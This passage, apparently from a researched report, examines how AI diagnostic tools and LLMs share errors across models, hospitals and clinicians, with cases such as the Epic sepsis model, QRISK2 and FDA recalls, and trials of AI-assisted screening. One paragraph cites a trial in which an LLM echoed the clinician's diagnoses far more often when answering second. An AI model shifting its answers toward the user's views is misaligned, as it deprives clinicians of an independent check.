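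Kim and colleagues also found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. A hospital that used suppliers' names to judge whether models were independent would have counted these as two separate opinions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. The researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

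similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models agree on 90% of questions with four options. If each is right half the time, independent errors would make them agree on 33%, so their similarity is 0.85. If each is right 90% of the time, independent errors would make them agree on 81%, so their similarity is only 0.46. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

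Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models and compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

Better models can make more similar errors and still fail fewer patients together. Suppose two weak models each miss 20% of diagnoses and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, while two strong models each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.6. Both weak models miss the same 8.8% of diagnoses, and both strong models miss the same 3.1%. But the second weak model catches 56% of the first one's misses, while the second strong model catches only 38%. As models improve, a second one may therefore add less, even though patients are better off overall.

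The largest correlation between LLM errors comes from outside medicine. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research cited in the paper.

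Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven publicly available AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 32 case questions based on real patients, mostly orthopaedic and mostly with scans. The systems passed only 21% of the time. All seven failed on 11 cases, whereas their individual pass rates would predict about six if their errors were independent. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option.

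Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second vendor is not really a second opinion. But their test was likely to produce this result, because they chose cases that contained a trap, and several of the wrong options were answers that AI systems had already given to open questions. Any two systems also got the same result, pass or fail, 74.4% of the time, not far above the 66.8% expected if their errors were independent. No doctors took the test, so it cannot show whether a human second opinion would have been better.

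In contrast, *LiveMedBench* (2026), another set of medical cases, finds little overlap between LLMs in the 100 cases on which each scored worst. The models wrote free-text answers, which an automated system graded against a list of criteria. A low score may depend on what a model left out, and omissions could vary more between models than the choice of a tempting wrong option on a multiple-choice test.

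### Asking the same model again

An LLM's answer can change from one attempt to the next, so a doctor might ask the same question several times and trust an answer that stays the same. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested how reliable such answers are. Their system generated eight answers to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. If the answers differed, it searched medical texts and tried again, for up to eight rounds.

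All eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions, 59% of the total. The system was wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, it was unanimous on 29%, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong.

Agreement still helped somewhat to indicate whether an answer was right. On MedQA, the error rate was 58.2% for questions that took four rounds to settle. But when all eight answers matched, the 100 wrong answers could not be distinguished from the 646 right ones by counting votes.

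The researchers then had the system look for evidence against its own unanimous answers. Across three sets of questions, it changed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. Contrary evidence therefore helped to expose errors, but most of the wrong answers stayed the same. On MedQA, telling the system to argue against the answer without giving it any new documents changed none of the 746 answers.

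The test used Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is much smaller than the models behind leading products. Another model of that size, trained for medical reasoning, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. The LLMs that doctors use most are probably wrong less often on such questions, so the 13.4% is not an estimate of their error rate. The test also compared eight answers from one model, so it doesn't directly show whether different models fail on the same questions.

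### Combining doctors with AI

Doctors learn from patients, teachers and colleagues as well as from text, so their errors might overlap less with an LLM's. Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 answers from physicians, and asked five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to list the five most likely diagnoses for each case. The table shows how often each source listed the correct diagnosis, with ranges covering the five LLMs.

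| Source | All cases | Cases the other side missed |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 51% | 30–38% (missed by an LLM) |
| Five physicians combined | 78% | 55–65% (missed by an LLM) |
| One LLM | 46–66% | 31–51% (missed by one physician) |
| One LLM | 46–66% | 17–32% (missed by five physicians) |

Physicians and LLMs each did worse on the cases that the other missed, so their errors were not independent. Even so, a single physician could supply about a third of the diagnoses that an LLM left out. When a physician and an LLM were both wrong, they gave the same wrong first choice less often than two LLMs did.

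A computer program combined the answers by giving each diagnosis points based on its rank on each list and the accuracy of the list's source. Wrong diagnoses tended to differ from list to list, while the correct one collected points from several lists. Adding one physician improved every LLM's results, even though four of the five LLMs were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one of the two best LLMs to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

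Combining LLMs can also help. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single LLMs listed the correct diagnosis among their top five in 59.0% of cases on average, groups of three in 75.3% and groups of four in 78.0%. These gains would be hard to achieve if the models all failed on the same patients.

These gains may be smaller today, because all of these LLMs are at least two years old and more accurate models make fewer errors for a physician or another model to correct. Zöller and colleagues also regard their improvement as an upper limit for clinical practice, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over common, straightforward ones.

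In imaging, doctors and AI seem to share more of their errors. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared radiologists with an AI tool on 454 cancers in the opposite breast of women who had already had breast cancer. Both found 205, the tool alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and both missed 145. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 85. The correlation between their errors is 0.54, somewhat higher than the 0.43 between readers and the older CAD software in the British trial. Following up every cancer that either one found would still have raised detection from the radiologists' 53.5% to 68.1%, but with more false alarms.

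*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on cancers that both human readers had missed. It found that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026).

Even a partly independent tool can catch some of what two doctors miss. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 head scans, 176 of which showed bleeding. At least one of the three tools flagged eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed. The number of bleeds that both radiologists and all three tools missed is unknown, because the researchers did not recheck scans that all five had called normal.

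Combining assessments can also reduce false alarms. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* used more than 300,000 mammograms from the United States and Sweden. No single algorithm outperformed American radiologists, but combining the best algorithms with one radiologist's assessment raised specificity.

In most of these comparisons, the doctors and the AI worked separately, and their errors may become more alike when one is given the other's answer. An LLM's answer can also shift toward the clinician's. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which an LLM gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. These figures come from a later analysis of 58 cases.

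Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital, before adopting an LLM, compare its clinicians' unaided diagnoses with the model's on the same patients to measure how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%, about twice the 0.71% that independent errors would produce. They know of no hospital that has published such a comparison for an LLM. The comparison would need many cases because shared errors are rare. Under the strict limit they suggest as an example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

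## When one tool errs at many hospitals

Tests on stored cases show that a shared model can fail the same patients wherever it is used. The best-documented failures in clinical practice involve risk scores and heart-monitoring software, not tools that read images. In most of these, the problem lay more in a definition, a setting or the link to the patient's record than in how the model weighed the evidence.

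### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize it early. In 2018, Epic released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals began using it.

Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

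The 2026 paper *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* reports the results of a 2021 study in which University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the chosen alert threshold, it flagged only 33% of the 2,552 admissions with sepsis and missed about 1,700. It sent alerts in 18% of all admissions, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

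Epic and the Michigan researchers got different results largely because they defined sepsis differently, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong given how Epic defined sepsis.

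The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can have a high AUC and still give little warning. Such a model is a poor second check because it tends to miss the same patients the doctor missed.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, which produces fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses on the wards, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the model would then flag even fewer sepsis cases than the 33% it flagged at the lower threshold, and its AUC, which covers all thresholds, would stay the same.

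The Michigan figures count patients the model missed. Doctors may have recognised many of them without an alert, so the study does not show that 1,700 diagnoses were missed, or how many were missed at the other hospitals. Still, the model had been on sale for about three years before this result appeared.

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 in four health systems in different parts of the country. The study applied the same threshold at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case.

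| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise in alerts. If only patients without alerts had left, the same 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of those remaining. The additional 410 alerts a day must have another source. The new patients may have been very ill, or the model may have misclassified COVID-19 as one of the infections in its training data. Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, so their study does not show how much each contributed.

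Even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

A new disease can also make different models less accurate at the same time, so buying from several suppliers would not fully protect hospitals from shared errors. At the University of Pennsylvania, an algorithm that prompts cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes became seven percentage points worse at predicting death during the pandemic, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. The lead author of a study of the algorithm said it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

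### The second version of the sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train further on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one.

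False alarms remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The study did not test whether the model reduced deaths.

A correction to a shared tool helps patients only at the hospitals that install it. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the original, three years after the new version came out and four years after the Michigan study.

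### QRISK2 in English general practice

An older case involved QRISK2, a conventional formula rather than a modern AI model. It estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and GPs (family doctors) use it to decide whether to offer cholesterol-lowering statins. Many used a version built into SystmOne, a records system from the company TPP.

SystmOne and QRISK2 used different codes for medical conditions. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's statement that some codes were missing from the tool before it became part of SystmOne, and that errors in translating between the two sets made the problem worse. The calculator could therefore misread a patient's history and give a score that was too high or too low. According to a letter from NHS England, reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, the fault arose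 when the software filled in the calculator from the patient's record. GPs got the right score if they cleared the form and typed in the details themselves, or if they used QRISK2 online.

Some of the errors dated from 2009. The letter says that TPP identified them in April 2016, but GP leaders said that pop-up messages had already been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. TPP told GPs about the scale of the problem on April 29 and disabled the calculator in May, on the instructions of the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The calculator was working again by June 9, when the MHRA (2016) announced the correction and described the overall risk to patients as low.

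TPP estimated that the errors had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. Spread evenly over seven years, that would be just over one patient a month at each practice. The average change in score was small, and a GP cannot tell that a score of 9% should have been 11%. But national guidance recommends offering statins above 10%, so an error of that size could change a patient's treatment.

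TPP expected each practice would have to see only a "handful" of patients again because their score had crossed a treatment threshold. If a handful means three, that is 7,800 people across all the practices. A problem this small at each site can go unnoticed for years and still affect thousands of patients.

Correcting the software took about six weeks from the first warning about the scale of the problem, but reviewing past decisions took longer. Practices had to review their patients' records, and the health service had to trace patients who had moved. The new scores used current information, so a change in a patient's score could reflect the old error, ageing or a new illness. For patients already taking statins, doctors could not know what the score would have been without treatment.

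### Heart-monitor readings that nobody reviewed

Philips runs a service for patients who wear a heart monitor outside hospital. Software analyses the heart tracing, and a technician reviews the events and reports the important ones to the patient's doctor. Between July 2022 and July 2024, some events never reached a technician because one analysis step was switched off. They included dangerous heart rhythms that an algorithm had already identified, according to FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*. The agency knew of reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem, though such reports do not establish that the fault caused the harm.

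FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) shows that a single copy of the software served 41,282 customers across the United States. The agency listed the cause as "use error", so the fault was a wrong setting, not an error by the algorithm. Philips wrote to its customers on December 18, 2024, five months after the affected period ended, and offered to reanalyse the recordings.

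The doctors received a report with events missing, or no urgent call, so they saw no error to question and could reasonably take this as good news.

### Recalls of AI devices

A recall does not always remove a device from use. In the heart-monitor case, the manufacturer only corrected the device. Two studies have matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall records.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled. It counted 182 recall events and attributed 109 to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. At the end of the study, 108 recall events were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

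*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Products that combined software with hardware were recalled more often (12.1%) than software alone (2.1%). The most commonly reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them, followed by software faults and unexpected output.

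These rates do not suggest that AI devices are unusually dangerous. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of these devices had been recalled, a lower rate than for other devices cleared through the same route. However, Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls, so their figures would omit any faults corrected that way.

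None of these studies describes an AI device whose model misdiagnosed patients at many hospitals, and there seems to be no public record of such a case. The lack of a record is weak evidence that no case has occurred. Both recall studies end in 2024, so they cannot rule out a case in 2025 or 2026, and neither counts misdiagnosed patients.

### Whether incident reports would reveal a shared error

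In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries involving a medical device to the FDA. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the resulting database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a sample of 823 AI devices. A blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies bacteria accounted for 594 of them.

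Suppose a mammography tool misses one type of cancer at 100 hospitals. For a useful report to reach the FDA, someone must first discover the cancer, perhaps a year later and at a different hospital. That person must then look up what the tool showed and decide that it malfunctioned. But a tool with 90% sensitivity misses about one cancer in ten, so a single miss looks like normal performance.

Babic and colleagues give a similar example. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, that case alone doesn't show a malfunction. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. The reporting system collects individual cases, so it isn't well suited to recording a fault that appears only across many cases.

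Even if several hospitals reported the missed cancers, the FDA would struggle to connect the reports. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. The database also does not record how often people use each device, so ten reports could mean a bad product or a very popular one.

Ren and colleagues found similar evidence when they searched the FDA's reports and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some matches, but these systems did not give a public warning before every recall.

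The documented cases came to light in other ways.

| Problem | Who noticed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Weak first version of the sepsis model | Researchers at one hospital | About three years from release to publication |
| Extra sepsis alerts during COVID-19 | Nurses | Three to four weeks |
| Wrong QRISK2 scores | The software supplier | About seven years |
| Missing heart-monitor events | The manufacturer | Up to about two years or more |

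The nurses noticed the problem quickly because every extra alert interrupted them. The heart-monitor fault removed information, and most of the QRISK2 errors changed a score only slightly. A diagnostic tool that stopped recognising one type of tumour would be more like these two cases than the flood of alerts, so existing reporting would probably not catch it early.

### How one model can fail differently at different hospitals

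The same software may work well at one hospital and badly at another, because hospitals have different scanners, patients and ways of recording information. Hospitals that share a tool may therefore not all miss the same kinds of patients.

The standard example is a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, whose results appear in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*. The researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two sites but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

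The model had partly learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. Small metal markers that technicians place on the image revealed the hospital, but so did many other parts of the image. On a sample of NIH images, 73% of small regions were each enough to identify the site with at least 95% certainty.

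Part of the fall at Indiana may therefore be due to the first figure being too high, rather than to the model reading Indiana's X-rays much worse. In another experiment, the researchers made pneumonia ten times more common at one training site than at the other. The model then did better on images from the training sites and worse on images from elsewhere.

The newer sepsis study shows how much performance still varies.

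| Second version of the sepsis model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. But all four health systems had trained the model further on their own patients, so they were not running identical software, and some of the variation may come from that training.

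Hospitals' errors can be related even when a model's performance varies between them. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before admission than sepsis that begins in hospital. Suppose it flags 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second at every hospital. If the cases that began in the emergency department are the first kind, it would flag 46% of all cases at Michigan and 59% at Emory. The results would differ even though the model had the same weakness at both hospitals, and moving a patient from one to the other would not make detection more likely.

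When a model's accuracy varies between hospitals because of differences in scanners or coding, a patient whose images it misreads at one hospital may be read correctly at another. When accuracy varies only because the hospitals see different mixes of patients, the model repeats its error on the same patient everywhere, and the differing accuracy rates hide this.

The new sepsis model also has a known gap of the second kind. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. When they are included, a threshold that catches 60% of the other cases catches 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

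A tool's performance can vary between hospitals, which weakens the prediction that a faulty tool would fail at all of them at once. It also means that a good result at one hospital is limited evidence about the next. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. If performance varies this much, each hospital needs evidence from its own patients.

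### Whether hospitals test their tools

Many hospitals do not have that evidence. In a 2023 survey, 65% of 2,425 US hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models. Hospitals with high operating margins also tested more, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Possible reasons for not testing include cost, a lack of technical staff and the belief that nobody requires it.

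Newer figures from ONC look much better at first. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI tested at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% tested for bias, and 79% checked or monitored models after introducing them. But the 2023 figures of 61% and 44% probably count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, since ONC's own 2023 figures for that group are almost the same. The like-for-like improvement is smaller:

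| Hospitals that tested most or all of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |

Hospitals described their own practices in these surveys, and a "test" could be anything from a full validation to a quick look at a supplier's report. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told a panel that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. His statement is hard to reconcile with the survey unless he meant a much stricter test. Scientific American reports that Stanford needed eight to ten months and 115 hours of work to audit two models.

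Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and a hospital checks it on 50 of them. By chance alone, the hospital could easily find any result between 46% and 74%, so it would probably not notice if the true figure had fallen to 50%. With the 2,552 cases in the first Michigan study, the margin would be about plus or minus two points. Hospitals that use the same model could pool their results, provided they also compare sites.

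The companies have more data and expertise. In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). But developers would still need the hospitals' records to learn what happened to the patients.

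Testing after approval matters more when there was little testing before it. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026), the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, and researchers had tested only three of them on outcomes such as death or readmission.

### How using a tool changes the data

A hospital monitors a diagnostic tool by comparing its output with patients' outcomes. Once doctors act on that output, however, the tool influences those outcomes.

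A useful warning can look like a false alarm if doctors act on it and prevent the illness. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would get seriously ill without help. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 20 of these illnesses. The records now show that only 20 of the 100 became ill, so the model seems half as accurate as it was, and a hospital might switch it off even though it helped prevent the other 20 illnesses.

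The bias can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics, and the patient's organs had started to fail. An alert can prompt those orders, so some patients may have met the definition because the model flagged them.

The researchers found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which counts against a large effect. But all four health systems had previously used alerts from the first version, so those alerts may have influenced the earlier rate too. The cleanest test would have been to run both versions without alerting staff, but the hospitals could not do this because they depended on the alerts for patient care.

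Retraining a model can make it worse. Eskenazi's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation, based on 130,000 critical care admissions at two US institutions, in which doctors act on a model's predictions and the hospital later retrains the model on the new records. Retraining could help at first but then lead to further decline, because the new records include patients who looked very ill but recovered after someone intervened. If the intervention is missing from the model's data, the model may learn to classify such patients as low risk.

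The same problem can spread between models. If one model helps prevent sepsis, it also prevents some deaths, so a second model that predicts death will learn from records that reflect the first model's effects. The researchers recommend that hospitals keep track of which patients' care a model has influenced. A supplier that retrains on records from many hospitals would need this information from all of them.

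The most serious gap in measuring overreliance concerns patients whom nobody suspects of having the disease. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis leaves out anyone who had it but never received a culture and antibiotics. If the model gives such a patient a low score and the doctor accepts it, the patient counts as not having sepsis and the prediction counts as correct. The same can happen in cancer screening, where a woman whose image isn't flagged seldom has a biopsy. Her cancer may appear later, but it counts as a miss only if someone links it to the earlier image.

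## Whether a more accurate shared tool is still worth the risk

Someone could accept that clinicians over-rely on tools, and that a shared tool repeats its mistakes everywhere, and still argue that every hospital should use the best tool available. The argument has three premises:

1. The tools improve results in practice.
2. A clinician's review adds little to a good tool's output, so deferring to the tool saves more patients than it harms.
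3. Clinicians' own errors are scattered. A shared tool makes errors coincide, but that is an acceptable price for making fewer of them.

The argument is strong because correlation does not change the average number of missed diagnoses. If every miss does the same harm, a tool that halves the average also halves the harm, no matter how the remaining errors are spread.

### Results in breast screening

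The best evidence that tools help comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the tool's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the tool marked suspicious findings. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the reading workload by 44%. If workload is measured by the number of readings, that cut means nearly nine in ten women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

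Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so a higher count does not prove a benefit. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

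| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that AI can replace most second readings without making screening much worse, but it doesn't show that screening with AI misses fewer cancers.

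The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier, while others may never have needed treatment.

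*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that was larger but not randomised. At least one radiologist used Vara's AI tool to read the mammograms of 260,739 women, while radiologists read those of another 201,079 without it. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the tool and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was about the same.

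The adjustment accounts for more than half of the difference of one cancer per 1,000 women, because the unadjusted rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it. Radiologists could choose the software for each examination. Some used the AI viewer for images that the tool had tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Correcting for this makes sense, but the result is less secure than one from a randomised trial. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which may never become invasive. Eisemann and colleagues left the analysis of interval cancers to a follow-up of two to three years.

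### Results in colonoscopy

Randomised trials of computer-aided detection (CAD) in colonoscopy usually found that it increased adenoma detection, but studies of routine practice generally did not. The largest exception is *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), which used data from over 334,000 colonoscopies to compare 42 US Veterans Health Administration facilities randomly chosen to receive CAD with 97 others.

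| Adenoma detection rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities with the tool | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| Control facilities | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The gain in adenoma detection relative to the control facilities was about five percentage points. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the gain was similar for endoscopists with high and low starting rates, which surprised Dominitz, who had expected those with low rates to benefit more. Endoscopists did not find significantly more cancers, and the researchers had no data on the size of the growths, so the extra adenomas could have been mostly small ones that would never have become dangerous.

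Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found no significant gain in detection from a tool they had developed. They randomly assigned 933 patients at five German practices to colonoscopy with or without the tool, and analysed results from 914. All ten endoscopists had more than ten years' experience. The detection rate was 34.5% with the tool and 32.9% without it, a difference of 1.6 points (95% confidence interval −4.5 to 7.7). That range includes the five-point gain in the veterans' study, so the two results are compatible. Lux and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a nine-point effect, and they estimate that confirming a 1.6-point effect would take more than 6,000 patients per group.

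The German endoscopists found almost the same number of adenomas with the tool (261) as without it (264), but those found with the tool tended to be smaller. Adenomas under 6 mm made up 73.9% of the total with the tool and 61.4% without it. The endoscopists found 29 advanced adenomas with the tool and 41 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the suggestion in the letter about the Japanese centre that CAD draws attention to tiny growths, though 70 advanced adenomas are too few to confirm this.

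Evidence that CAD reduces bowel cancer itself is still weak. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes an analysis of US health records that found fewer interval cancers in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019. Better equipment or another change between those periods could explain the difference. Calafiore (2026) writes in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that a large randomised trial in Europe should show whether CAD reduces bowel cancer and deaths from it.

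The first premise therefore holds for detection, though the gains are modest and vary between settings. None of these studies has shown that the tools save lives.

### What a clinician's review adds

In early trials with LLMs, clinicians using the tool did worse than the tool alone, which suggests that they did not improve on its answers. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 raised physicians' median diagnostic score by only two points, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

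One explanation was that physicians did not know how to use an LLM well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the clinician's and criticise both. The 70 clinicians worked on the same kind of written cases as in Goh and colleagues' trial.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
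| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of working with the AI beat conventional resources, but neither beat the AI alone. The differences between the last three rows were not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the clinicians made the AI's answers worse. The clinicians in the second row scored the 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, so some of their gain may have come from reconsidering. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores improved in 52 cases and worsened in 12.

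*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of many such studies and also found that clinicians using AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

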